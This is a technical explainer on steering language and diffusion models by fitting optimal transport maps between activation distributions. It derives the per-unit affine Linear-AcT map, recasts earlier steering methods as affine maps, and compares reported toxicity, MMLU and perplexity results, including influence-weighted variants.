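# Optimal transport maps between activation distributions for steering language and diffusion models

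## Steering by activations and the idea of optimal transport

Activation steering changes a generative model's output by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its trained parameters. Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics about moving one distribution of mass onto another at the least total cost. Some recent steering methods combine the two. They record the distribution of a model's activations on one kind of input (such as toxic sentences) and on another (such as harmless sentences), then fit a map that carries the first distribution onto the second. The appeal is largely practical. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* that retraining a large model is expensive and can harm unrelated abilities, whereas a few hundred example sentences are enough to fit such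 an intervention.

### Activations, units and layers

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, then applies a feed-forward network to each token's vector separately. The layer adds its results to the vector that came in, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

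Each number the network computes while processing an input is an activation, and each coordinate of a layer's vector is a unit. A unit's position in the network is fixed, but its activation changes with every token. GPT-2-XL, a small language model from 2019, has 1,600 units in its residual stream. Suppose someone feeds a model 500 toxic sentences and averages one unit's activation over the tokens of each sentence. The resulting 500 numbers are a sample from that unit's source distribution. Doing the same with 500 harmless sentences gives a sample from its target distribution. Rodríguez and colleagues average over tokens because they found this more robust than keeping only the last token's activation, which many earlier methods do.

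Normalisation layers sit between the main computations. For each token, a normalisation layer divides the vector by a measure of its size (some versions subtract the vector's average first), then multiplies each unit by its own learned factor. This keeps values in a moderate range at any depth in the network. Rodríguez and colleagues found that normalisation layers were generally the best place to apply transport maps. Their explanation, which they call naive, is that rescaling keeps the source and target distributions within a reasonable range, which makes the fitted map more reliable.

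A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and runs a network called the denoiser several times. Each pass removes some of the noise, guided by a text prompt, until an image remains. The denoiser is also a stack of layers with activations, whether it is a convolutional network, as in Stable Diffusion XL, or a transformer, as in FLUX.1.

### Steering by adding a vector

The simplest way to steer a model is to add a vector to its activations. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the residual stream at one layer while the model processed a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered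 model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that contained wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

A vector from a single pair of prompts also captures any unrelated differences between them. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) therefore averaged over many pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the final answer letter, which stood for either the desired behaviour or its opposite. They tested the vectors on held-out questions. Without steering, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the answer matching corrigibility (consenting to changes in oneself) an average probability of 0.57. Adding the vector raised this to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. Steering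 had little effect on sycophancy in the same test, where the average probability was 0.63 without steering and slightly lower whether the vector was added or subtracted.

The examples need not come in pairs. Take a source set with activations $a_1,\dots,a_{n_A}$ at some layer and a target set with activations $b_1,\dots,b_{n_B}$. The difference-in-means method, in the notation of *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), is

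$$v = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_j b_j - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_i a_i, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \alpha v,$$

where $x$ is the activation vector on a new input and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Other methods obtain the direction differently. ITI-C (short for inference-time intervention), for instance, takes it from a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The step that follows is the same: every input receives the same push.

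Text quality falls as $\alpha$ grows. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human readers both rated free text lower at larger multipliers, so they restricted the range. In tests on toxicity, fear and sadness, *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) found that the steering effect levels off as strength increases, while the text becomes sharply less fluent and more repetitive.

Strong steering may make text less fluent because it moves activations to places where ordinary text never puts them, and the later layers weren't trained on such inputs. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this fairly directly in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained a diffusion model on one billion activations from web text so that it learned what natural activations look like. To repair a steered activation, they added noise to it and then used the diffusion model to remove the noise.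 Across tests of sentiment, single features and personas, the repaired activations gave more fluent text at the same level of steering effect. So at least part of the lost fluency comes from leaving the natural distribution, not just from adding the concept. But the steering vectors were often at least as long as the activations, so the experiments provide less evidence about gentler steering.

### The earth-moving problem

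If the goal is to end up among natural activations of the target kind, it makes sense to aim for that directly, and optimal transport is the theory of how to do it. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) traces the theory to a memoir that Gaspard Monge submitted to the French Académie des Sciences in 1781. Monge considered how to fill a ditch from a pile of sand of equal volume with the least effort.

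Write $\mu$ for the distribution of sand in the pile and $\nu$ for the shape of the ditch. A transport map $T$ sends the grain at $x$ to the place $T(x)$. The map does its job if the sand, after the move, has exactly the distribution $\nu$. Mathematicians then call $\nu$ the push-forward of $\mu$ through $T$ and write $T_\#\mu=\nu$. Many maps usually meet this condition. If pile and ditch are the same bell curve centred on zero, leaving every grain in place works, and so does swapping left and right. The cost picks between them. With squared distance, the most common choice, the problem is

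$$\min_{T:\,T_\#\mu=\nu} \int \lVert T(x)-x\rVert^2\, d\mu(x).$$

For steering, $\mu$ is the source distribution of activations and $\nu$ the target. The push-forward condition requires the steered activations to match the target distribution, and minimizing the cost keeps movement as small as that condition allows. *Steering by Influence* (2026) justifies using transport on the grounds that a steering map should disturb the activations' role in reasoning and other unrelated work as little as possible. Squared distance is only a proxy for this disturbance because it treats all directions alike, while a small move along a direction on which later layers depend heavily could do more harm than a large move elsewhere.

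Monge's version has a gap. If all the sand sits at a single point and the ditch has two separate halves, no map can fill it, because a map sends each point to one place only. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich relaxed the problem by letting mass split. In place of a map he used a plan $\gamma$, a joint distribution over starting and finishing places whose two marginals are $\mu$ and $\nu$. The cost of the cheapest plan yields a distance between distributions, the Wasserstein distance:

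$$W_2(\mu,\nu)=\min_{\gamma}\left(\int \lVert x-y\rVert^2\, d\gamma(x,y)\right)^{1/2}.$$

Using the distance to the first power gives $W_1$ in the same way. The Wasserstein distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as they move farther apart. Between two point masses, it equals the distance between the points, whereas the total variation distance, as Chewi and colleagues note, is 1 whenever the points differ, however far apart they are.

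### The cheapest map on a line

The optimal map is hard to estimate from a few hundred samples in a space of thousands of dimensions. Rodríguez and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating each unit separately. Each one-dimensional problem can then be solved exactly by sorting both samples and matching them in order.

If a unit has the values 1, 2 and 3 on the source examples and 3, 5 and 7 on the target examples, there are six ways to pair the source and target values one-to-one.

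| Targets for 1, 2 and 3 | Squared distances | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 7 | 4 + 9 + 16 | 29 |
| 3, 7, 5 | 4 + 25 + 4 | 33 |
| 5, 3, 7 | 16 + 1 + 16 | 33 |
| 5, 7, 3 | 16 + 25 + 0 | 41 |
| 7, 3, 5 | 36 + 1 + 4 | 41 |
| 7, 5, 3 | 36 + 9 + 0 | 45 |

The sorted pairing wins. For the general case, take two source values $a<b$ and two target values $c<d$. If the pairs cross, so that $a$ goes to $d$ and $b$ to $c$, then the extra cost over the uncrossed pairing is

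$$(a-d)^2+(b-c)^2-(a-c)^2-(b-d)^2 = 2(b-a)(d-c) > 0.$$

Swapping the two targets therefore always lowers the total. Each swap also leaves fewer pairs out of order, so finitely many swaps produce the sorted matching. *Exact Optimal Transport by Matching* (2026) proves in the same way that sorting is optimal for any convex function of the displacement. Peyré (2025) notes in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* that sorting is the only optimal matching when the values are distinct and the function is strictly convex, as the square is. Plain distance is convex but not strictly convex, and under it all six matchings in the example tie at a total of 9.

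For whole distributions, "match in order" becomes "match equal percentiles". The cumulative distribution function $F_\mu(x)$ gives the share of the source at or below $x$. The quantile function $Q_\nu(r)$ runs the other way for the target: given a share $r$, it returns the value at or below which that share lies. The optimal map applies one after the other,

$$T(x) = Q_\nu\big(F_\mu(x)\big).$$

In the example, two thirds of the source values are at or below 2, and the target value at the two-thirds mark is 5, so 2 goes to 5. Likewise, a unit's activation at the 90th percentile for toxic text moves to the 90th percentile for harmless text. The formula requires a source with no probability mass concentrated at a single value, because a map would have to send all of that mass to one target value. Photo editors use the same construction to give one greyscale image the brightness histogram of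 another.

The same matching gives the Wasserstein distance on the line. The squared distance is the average squared gap between equal percentiles, $W_2^2=\int_0^1 (Q_\mu(r)-Q_\nu(r))^2\,dr$. For the six points above, this average is $29/3$, so the distance is about 3.1.

### What a constant shift leaves wrong

Adding the difference in means is also a transport map of sorts, and in one case it is the optimal one. Between two bell curves on a line with means $m_\mu, m_\nu$ and standard deviations $\sigma_\mu, \sigma_\nu$, the optimal map and the distance are

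$$T(x)=m_\nu+\frac{\sigma_\nu}{\sigma_\mu}(x-m_\mu), \qquad W_2^2=(m_\mu-m_\nu)^2+(\sigma_\mu-\sigma_\nu)^2.$$

When the standard deviations are equal, the map is just a mean shift. If they differ, a mean shift removes the first term of the distance but leaves the second unchanged, because adding a constant to every value doesn't change how spread out the values are.

The six points behave the same way. Shifting 1, 2 and 3 by the difference in means gives 4, 5 and 6, whereas the target is 3, 5 and 7. The reverse shift turns 3, 5 and 7 into 0, 2 and 4, but the target is now 1, 2 and 3, so 0 and 4 fall outside its range. The main argument for transport over addition is that a constant shift matches the mean but may still move individual activations to values the model has never had to process.

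Rodríguez and colleagues compared the standard deviations of activations on toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and found them unequal. They also found that activations in current models mostly have a single peak, which is why their method, Linear-AcT, uses a straight-line approximation to $Q_\nu\circ F_\mu$ in each unit. Because the spreads differ, a shift alone doesn't match the target distribution. Whether this matters for the text depends on how large the difference in spread is relative to the difference in means. In the six-point example, the shift alone reduces the total squared gap from 29 to 2.

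### How researchers measure the results

A steering method has to change the target behaviour without impairing the model's other capabilities, so experiments include at least one measure of each.

The usual test for toxicity is RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings known to draw toxic continuations from language models. Rodríguez and colleagues pick 1,000 of them at random, let the model continue each, and report the percentage of continuations that a classifier flags as toxic. The classifier is RoBERTa, a small language model, fine-tuned for this task. Turner and colleagues used the same prompts but scored the continuations with Perspective API, an online toxicity-scoring service, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

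The alternative is to ask a second language model to judge whether a text is toxic or mentions football, for example. Some judges answer yes or no, while Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 score texts from 1 to 10. The measured toxicity depends heavily on the method. On unsteered Gemma2-2B, the RoBERTa classifier flagged 4.2% of continuations, while Llama3-8B-instruct as judge flagged 13.4%. For Llama3-8B, which is closely related to the judge, the figures were 5.8% and 15.0%.

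Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big),$$

the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token. A perplexity of 14 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Experimenters use it in two ways, which are easy to confuse. Perplexity on Wikipedia has the steered model predict 20,000 fixed sentences, and a rise means that steering has damaged its grasp of ordinary text. Perplexity under Mistral-7B has a separate, unsteered model read what the steered one wrote, and a rise means that the writing has become odd. The second use has a blind spot, since text that loops on one phrase is easy to predict. *A Coin Flip Per Token* tracks repetition separately.

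MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from the sciences to the humanities. In the five-shot version, the model sees five solved questions before each new one. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Without steering, Gemma2-2B scores 53.1% and Llama3-8B scores 65.3%, so losing a point or two to steering is modest.

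Rodríguez and colleagues evaluate steered images with CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one shared vector space, where an image lies close to a caption that fits it. They measure style by the share of images that lie closer to "A picture of a" followed by the name of the style than to "A picture of something". They measure how well the content is preserved with the CLIPScore, the cosine similarity between the steered image and the original prompt, which does not mention the style. Even a perfect result should lower the CLIPScore somewhat, because a watercolour of a cat on a laptop no longer quite matches the plain prompt.

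## An affine map for each unit

The exact quantile map is too large to store for every unit. It requires keeping the sorted source and target samples, perhaps a thousand numbers per unit, and looking up each new activation among them. In Linear-AcT, Rodríguez and colleagues therefore keep only a slope $\omega$ and an offset $\beta$ for each unit, which define the affine map $T(a)=\omega a+\beta$.

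### Fitting the line

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run $n$ source sentences and $n$ target sentences through the model and record every unit's activation at every token.
2. Average over the tokens, so that each sentence supplies one number per unit.
3. For each unit, sort the $n$ source numbers and, separately, the $n$ target numbers.
4. Fit the line that best predicts the $i$-th smallest target number from the $i$-th smallest source number.

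During generation, the method replaces each new activation $a$ in a unit with $\omega a+\beta$. If the user sets the strength $\lambda$ below 1, it moves the activation only part of the way to that value.

Write $a_{(1)}\le\dots\le a_{(n)}$ and $b_{(1)}\le\dots\le b_{(n)}$ for the sorted values, and $m_a$ and $m_b$ for their means. The last step minimises

$$E(\omega,\beta)=\sum_i\big(b_{(i)}-\omega a_{(i)}-\beta\big)^2 .$$

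The derivative with respect to $\beta$ is zero when the errors sum to zero, which gives $\beta=m_b-\omega m_a$. The line therefore always sends the source mean to the target mean. Now subtract the means and write $\tilde a_{(i)}=a_{(i)}-m_a$ and $\tilde b_{(i)}=b_{(i)}-m_b$. The error becomes $\sum_i(\tilde b_{(i)}-\omega\tilde a_{(i)})^2$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\omega=\frac{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}\tilde b_{(i)}}{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}^2},\qquad \beta=m_b-\omega m_a .$$

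This is ordinary linear regression, except that the pairs come from sorting the two samples, since the toxic and harmless sentences have no natural pairing. Random pairing would give a slope of zero on average, and the map would send every activation to roughly the target mean.

The preprint by Rodríguez and colleagues mistakenly has $\sum_i\tilde b_{(i)}^2$ in the denominator of its formula. The formula as printed there gives the slope of the reverse map, from target to source. The version published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, has the correct denominator.

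Take a unit with source values $A=(0,1,2,5)$ and target values $B=(3,4,5,6)$. The means are 2 and 4.5, so the centred values are $(-2,-1,0,3)$ and $(-1.5,-0.5,0.5,1.5)$. Then

$$\omega=\frac{3+0.5+0+4.5}{4+1+0+9}=\frac{8}{14}\approx0.571,\qquad \beta=4.5-0.571\times2\approx3.357 .$$

Rodríguez and colleagues test Mean-AcT alongside Linear-AcT. Mean-AcT shifts the mean by fixing the slope at 1 and adding $m_b-m_a$, which is 2.5 here. The table also includes the formula for Gaussian distributions, which has slope $\sigma_b/\sigma_a\approx0.598$.

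| Source value | Sorted target | Mean-AcT | Bell-curve formula | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.30 | 3.36 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.90 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 5 | 6 | 7.5 | 6.29 | 6.21 |

The mean shift sends 5 to 7.5, well above anything in the target sample. Linear-AcT sends it to 6.21, which is still slightly too high because a straight line can't follow the bend in these four pairs. With the preprint's misprinted denominator, the slope would be 1.6 and 5 would map to 9.3, so copying that formula into code would cause a substantial error.

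### How closely the line matches the target

Rodríguez and colleagues warn against confusing their slope with the bell-curve one. The two differ by a single factor. If $r$ is the correlation between the sorted samples, then $\sum_i\tilde a_{(i)}\tilde b_{(i)}=n\,r\,\sigma_a\sigma_b$ and $\sum_i\tilde a_{(i)}^2=n\sigma_a^2$, so

$$\omega=r\,\frac{\sigma_b}{\sigma_a}.$$

In the example, $r\approx0.956$. *Taylor Diagram and Wasserstein Distance for Model Evaluation* (2026) calls $r$ the quantile correlation coefficient and notes that it is the highest correlation possible under any pairing of the two distributions. $r$ is never negative, and it equals 1 only when one distribution is a shifted and stretched copy of the other.

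The slope is never negative, so the map preserves the order of activations. In one dimension, any order-preserving map is an optimal transport map onto the distribution it produces. Linear-AcT is therefore an optimal transport map, but the distribution it produces only approximates the target. That distribution is also slightly too narrow, with standard deviation $\omega\sigma_a=r\sigma_b$ instead of $\sigma_b$.

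The shortfall is small unless the shapes differ a lot. Between a flat distribution and a bell curve, $r$ is $\sqrt{3/\pi}\approx0.977$, so the output is about 2% too narrow. Between an exponential distribution, which has one long tail, and a bell curve, $r\approx0.903$ and the shortfall is nearly 10%.

A decomposition of the squared Wasserstein distance, which *Basic statistics for probabilistic symbolic variables* (2011) proves in an appendix, makes it possible to compare the maps exactly:

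$$W_2^2=\underbrace{(m_a-m_b)^2}_{\text{location}}+\underbrace{(\sigma_a-\sigma_b)^2}_{\text{size}}+\underbrace{2\sigma_a\sigma_b(1-r)}_{\text{shape}} .$$

Shifting and stretching a distribution leaves $r$ unchanged, so one can work out what remains after each map.

| Map | Squared distance left over | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | all three terms | 7.00 |
| Mean-AcT | $(\sigma_a-\sigma_b)^2+2\sigma_a\sigma_b(1-r)$ | 0.75 |
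| Bell-curve formula | $2\sigma_b^2(1-r)$ | 0.110 |
| Linear-AcT | $\sigma_b^2(1-r^2)$ | 0.107 |

Linear-AcT always has the smallest squared error because it is a least-squares fit, but the Gaussian formula's error is only $\sigma_b^2(1-r)^2$ larger. Someone who cares more about matching the spread could reasonably use the Gaussian slope with almost no loss of accuracy. The Gaussian formula also extends to many dimensions. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) gives the optimal affine map between two multivariate Gaussians and states that the distance between them is a lower bound on the distance between any two distributions with the same means and covariances. In one dimension, this bound is equivalent to the shape term never being negative.

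Most of the gain in the example comes from the shift, and the slope removes most of what is left. To check how well the fitted lines match real activations, Rodríguez and colleagues plotted toxic, non-toxic and transported distributions for Gemma2-2B. From each of five layers, they chose the unit with the largest leftover cost relative to the means and spreads. Even in these difficult cases, the transported distribution overlapped the target well. Similar plots for ITI-C showed poorer overlap, with some units barely moving and others overshooting. The evidence is visual and covers only a few units, but choosing the worst ones makes it more persuasive than a random selection.

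A distribution with two separate peaks may need a curved map instead of an affine one, an option Rodríguez and colleagues do not pursue. Each unit's map is also fitted separately, so even a perfect fit in every unit might not reproduce the correlations between units.

### Averaging over tokens

A sentence of 20 tokens gives each unit 20 activations. Keeping them all would multiply the storage needed for fitting, so most steering methods pool them into a single number. Rodríguez and colleagues compared four pooling methods for Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B, using toxicity as the test.

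| Pooling | Toxic continuations (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17 | 53.06 |
| Minimum | 0.77 | 45.85 |
| Maximum | 1.80 | 47.01 |
| Last token | 0.47 | 48.49 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 51.87 |

The last token gives the lowest toxicity, but it lowers the MMLU score by 4.6 points, whereas the mean lowers it by 1.2. The difference in toxicity is small by comparison, so the case for the mean is that it damages the model least for a similar effect. The experiment covers only one model and one task, and another task might favour a different choice.

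There is an apparent mismatch here, because steps 2 to 4 fit the line to sentence averages while generation applies it to single tokens. For an affine map this matters less than it might seem. Mapping every token and then averaging gives the same result as averaging and then mapping:

$$\frac1K\sum_{t=1}^{K}(\omega a_t+\beta)=\omega\Big(\frac1K\sum_{t=1}^{K}a_t\Big)+\beta .$$

Because the map is affine, if it carries the source averages onto the target averages, it still does so when applied token by token. A curved map wouldn't have this property. But individual tokens vary much more than sentence averages do, and the fit doesn't ensure that their spread after mapping matches that of tokens in target sentences.

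An increasing line also commutes with taking the maximum, the minimum or the last token. The choice of pooling therefore determines which feature of a sentence the map matches. Max pooling fits the line to each unit's highest activation in a sentence, but the line is then applied to the unit's ordinary activations too, which may be why max pooling did badly on both measures.

### Storage and running cost

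Linear-AcT stores two numbers per unit. In Gemma2-2B, Rodríguez and colleagues steer the normalisation layers that follow the attention and feed-forward blocks. There are 52 of these, with 2,304 units each. At four bytes per number, the maps take up

$$2\times52\times2304\times4\ \text{bytes}\approx0.91\ \text{MB}.$$

That is about 240,000 numbers for a model with about two billion parameters. Restricting each map to the range of source values seen during fitting requires two more numbers per unit, which take up another 0.91 MB.

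Fitting needs no gradients. Running the example sentences through the model takes the most compute, and sorting takes less. At generation time, each steered unit needs one multiplication and one addition, which is negligible next to the model's matrix products.

Even this small cost disappears if the user fixes the strength in advance. Moving an activation a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to its transported value gives

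$$(1-\lambda)a+\lambda(\omega a+\beta)=\tilde\omega a+\lambda\beta,\qquad \tilde\omega=1+\lambda(\omega-1).$$

Suppose the activation comes out of a linear operation $\gamma x+\delta$, where $x$ is the input and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are trained parameters. Steering turns it into

$$\tilde\omega\gamma x+(\tilde\omega\delta+\lambda\beta),$$

which is again linear in $x$. One can overwrite $\gamma$ with $\tilde\omega\gamma$ and $\delta$ with $\tilde\omega\delta+\lambda\beta$, then run the model exactly as before. For a layer with a weight matrix, $\gamma$ is the row of weights that feeds the unit. The steered model is then the same size and speed as the original, though the user can no longer adjust the strength without restoring the old parameters.

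This folding works only if the map applies to every value. A map that changes only the values within a certain range is not affine as a whole, so folding can't reproduce it. Rodríguez and colleagues use such a range by default when they suppress a concept, including toxicity, so in that setting the map still adds a small amount of computation each time the model runs.

### Earlier methods as affine maps

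Rodríguez and colleagues argue that many earlier steering methods are special cases of Linear-AcT and that most amount to a mean shift. The methods in question come from five papers:

- ActAdd is the single-pair method of Turner and colleagues.
- CAA is the many-pair method of Panickssery and colleagues.
- ITI comes from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), who in *Inference-Time Intervention* shift the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel components of an attention layer.
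- Det comes from *Self-conditioning pre-trained language models* (2021). It finds the "expert" units that best detect a concept and fixes each at its typical value when the concept is present, whatever the input.
- AURA and Det-zero appear in *Whispering Experts* by Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024). Det-zero sets the expert units to zero, and AURA scales them down.

The claim is right about the methods' form. Each method turns an activation $a$ into $\omega a+\beta$, whichever layers, units and tokens it modifies.

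| Method | Slope | Offset | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Det | 0 | $m_b$ | Mean on concept sentences |
| Det-zero | 0 | 0 | Fixed in advance |
| ActAdd | 1 | $c\,(a^+-a^-)$ | One pair of prompts, $c$ tuned |
| CAA | 1 | $c\,(m_b-m_a)$ | Many pairs, $c$ chosen by the user |
| ITI, mean version | 1 | $\alpha\sigma\theta$ | $\theta$ along the difference in means, $\alpha$ tuned |
| ITI-C | 1 | $\alpha\sigma\theta$ | $\theta$ from a classifier, $\alpha$ tuned |
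| AURA | $2(1-\mathrm{AUROC})$ | 0 | How well the unit detects toxicity |
| Mean-AcT | 1 | $m_b-m_a$ | Difference in means |
| Linear-AcT | $\sum\tilde a\tilde b/\sum\tilde a^2$ | $m_b-\omega m_a$ | Sorted samples |

But any two numbers define an affine map, so a method should count as a special case of transport only if its numbers were chosen to carry one distribution onto another.

CAA passes this test. The average of the differences over pairs equals the difference of the averages, so with $c=1$ CAA is a mean shift, which is what least squares gives when the slope is fixed at 1. However, Panickssery and colleagues measure the difference at the answer letter and add it at every token after the prompt, so they steer a different distribution from the one they match.

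ActAdd is the same fit with a single example on each side. One example has no spread, so the formula for $\omega$ gives $0/0$ and one can estimate only a shift. Turner and colleagues also align the difference with a chosen position in the user's prompt, so only some tokens receive it, and they tune both the layer and the coefficient.

ITI chooses the direction and distance of its shift separately. Li and colleagues add $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to a head's output, where $\theta$ is the direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of activations along it, and $\alpha$ is a strength they find by trial. They say they have no theoretical argument for the best value. In the mean version, $\theta$ points from the mean activation for false answers to the mean for true ones, so a suitable $\alpha$ would reproduce a mean shift. In ITI-C, $\theta$ comes from the linear classifier. Moving along it makes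 the classifier more confident that the answer is true, but there may be no $\alpha$ that brings the activations to the target mean, let alone matches the target distribution.

Det is close to the least-squares transport map with its slope fixed at 0. That map has $\beta=m_b$, which differs from Det's value only because Det uses each sentence's maximum instead of its average. The output has no spread, so the unit loses whatever else it was encoding. Rodríguez and colleagues mislabel this map as Det-zero, which Suau and colleagues define with both slope and intercept equal to 0 and therefore don't fit to a target. On the model MPT-7B, Suau and colleagues found that silencing a small number of expert units reduced toxicity somewhat, but silencing more than about 2,000 raised both perplexity and toxicity. Halving the same units' activations did less harm and let them intervene on about 4,000.

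AURA develops this idea by giving each unit its own factor, based on the unit's AUROC. This is the chance that a random toxic sentence produces a higher activation in the unit than a random non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one. AURA leaves units at or below 0.5 alone and multiplies the others by $2(1-\mathrm{AUROC})$, which sets a perfect detector's output to zero. The factor depends only on the order of the values, not on their size, so it can't be adjusted to match a particular target distribution. If the toxic sentences give the values 3, 4, 5 and 6 from the earlier example, and the harmless ones give 0, 1, 2 and 5, the AUROC is 0.84 and the factor is 0.31. AURA then moves the toxic values to between 0.9 and 1.9, with a standard deviation of 0.35, although the harmless values have a standard deviation of 1.87. It may still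 reduce toxicity, but not by matching the harmless distribution.

RePE (representation engineering), also on Rodríguez and colleagues' list, computes a new offset from each input, so it is a shift for any single input but not one fixed map across inputs.

The earlier methods share Linear-AcT's form, but only the mean shifts and Det are restricted versions of its fit. Putting the methods in a common form is still useful because it reduces the choice between them to two numbers per unit. It also shows that comparing Mean-AcT with Linear-AcT tests the new ingredient, the slope, because the two use the same data and pooling and differ only in that respect. They perform about equally well on toxicity, so the framework's success there is not yet evidence that the slope helps.

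### Weighting the examples

Linear-AcT gives every example sentence the same weight, even though some toxic comments are clearer examples of toxicity than others. *Steering by Influence* proposes weighting each example by how much it contributes to the concept. It estimates that contribution with influence functions, which approximate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more.

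The method first needs a numerical measure of the concept. It uses short sentence openings, each with two possible endings, where only one expresses the concept. The measure is the log-probability per token of the concept ending minus that of the other. Let $q$ be the average gradient of this measure with respect to the model's parameters, after rescaling each opening's gradient to length 1. An example $z$ then gets the score

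$$I(z)=-\,q^\top(G+\delta\,\mathrm{Id})^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where $L(z)$ is the model's loss on the example, $\theta$ now stands for the parameters, Id is the identity matrix, $\delta$ is a small positive constant, and $G$ measures how sharply the model's predictions respond to parameter changes. The researchers estimate $G$ from 100 extracts of Wikipedia articles. Its inverse discounts changes that would disturb predictions on ordinary text, so a high score goes to an example that would strengthen the concept without changing much else. They approximate $G$ by separate blocks for separate weight matrices, which gives each example a different score in each layer.

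The scores then have to become weights. In each layer the method standardises them to $s_1,\dots,s_N$ and sets

$$w_m=\frac{e^{s_m/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}} .$$

A very large temperature $\tau$ restores equal weights, while a very small one puts all the weight on the top example.

Pairing the $i$-th values no longer works when the weights are unequal. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) describes the standard solution, the north-west corner rule. The rule sorts both samples, moves as much weight as possible from the lowest source value to the lowest target value, advances past whichever value has no weight left to match, and repeats. It also handles samples of different sizes, and after sorting it takes about as many steps as there are values.

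Return to $A=(0,1,2,5)$ with equal weights, and give the targets 3, 4, 5 and 6 the weights 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Half of the weight at 0 goes to 3 and half to 4. All the weight at 1 goes to 5, and both 2 and 5 go to 6. This is one of Kantorovich's plans, which allow mass to split, and fitting a line by least squares turns it back into a map. The slope is the covariance under the plan divided by the source variance, and the offset uses the weighted target mean:

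$$\omega=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}=\frac{6}{14}\approx0.429,\qquad \beta=5.125-0.429\times2\approx4.268 .$$

Giving the high targets more weight raises the line. The value 0 moves to 4.27, compared with 3.36 in the unweighted fit, and 5 moves to 6.41, compared with 6.21. When the aim is to suppress a concept, the weights go on the source examples instead, because those contain it.

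Concentrating the weight makes the line noisier, because it then rests on fewer examples. The effective sample size, $1/\sum_m w_m^2$, is the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative. For 1,000 toxic comments, it fell to between 10 and 100 in the middle layers, which the researchers consider a good compromise.

They tested the weights with Linear-AcT and with LinEAS, a related method that trains the lines in all layers together. The first toxicity column below comes from their test on Jigsaw, a collection of labelled online comments, and the second from RealToxicityPrompts. Both tests use a language model to judge toxicity.

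| Model and method | Toxic, Jigsaw (%) | Toxic, RealToxicityPrompts (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, unsteered | 34.4 | 10.7 | 32.3 | 55.0 |
| Linear-AcT | 8.3 | 1.6 | 32.4 | 52.4 |
| Linear-AcT, weighted | 3.1 | 1.6 | 51.6 | 43.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.5 | 4.1 | 32.4 | 52.0 |
| LinEAS, weighted | 1.8 | 3.4 | 34.6 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unsteered | 26.8 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 56.2 |
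| Linear-AcT | 25.7 | 7.1 | 26.1 | 51.7 |
| Linear-AcT, weighted | 17.7 | 6.4 | 34.7 | 27.6 |
| LinEAS | 10.1 | 4.7 | 25.5 | 55.4 |
| LinEAS, weighted | 5.2 | 3.9 | 25.1 | 55.4 |

The weights look worthwhile for LinEAS. On Llama they halve toxicity in the Jigsaw test without lowering MMLU, although they improve RealToxicityPrompts results by less than one percentage point on both models. They are hard to recommend for Linear-AcT. On Gemma they lower MMLU by 8.6 points without improving RealToxicityPrompts results, and on Llama they lower MMLU almost to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

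The same weakness appeared when the aim was to make models write about a given object, such as a balloon or a church. On Gemma, weighting Linear-AcT raised the average share of texts on the topic only from 71% to 72%, while Wikipedia perplexity rose from 91 to about 1,010. On Llama, the share fell from 25% to 3%. Weighting did better on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. With 32 pairs of examples, it raised the share of questions Gemma answered correctly from 24.5% to 27.8%. With 1,024 pairs, it no longer raised that share, but the average probability Gemma gave to true answers still rose from 40% to 48%.

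The scores seem to contain new information. The researchers compared them with a score that takes much less compute and is based on how far each example's activations lie along the concept direction. Across toxic examples on Gemma, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.32. But the weights also tend to favour more extreme examples, which could lengthen every move. The researchers leave a comparison at equal perplexity or MMLU to future work, so part of the extra effect may come from steering harder.

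## Fitting maps across many layers

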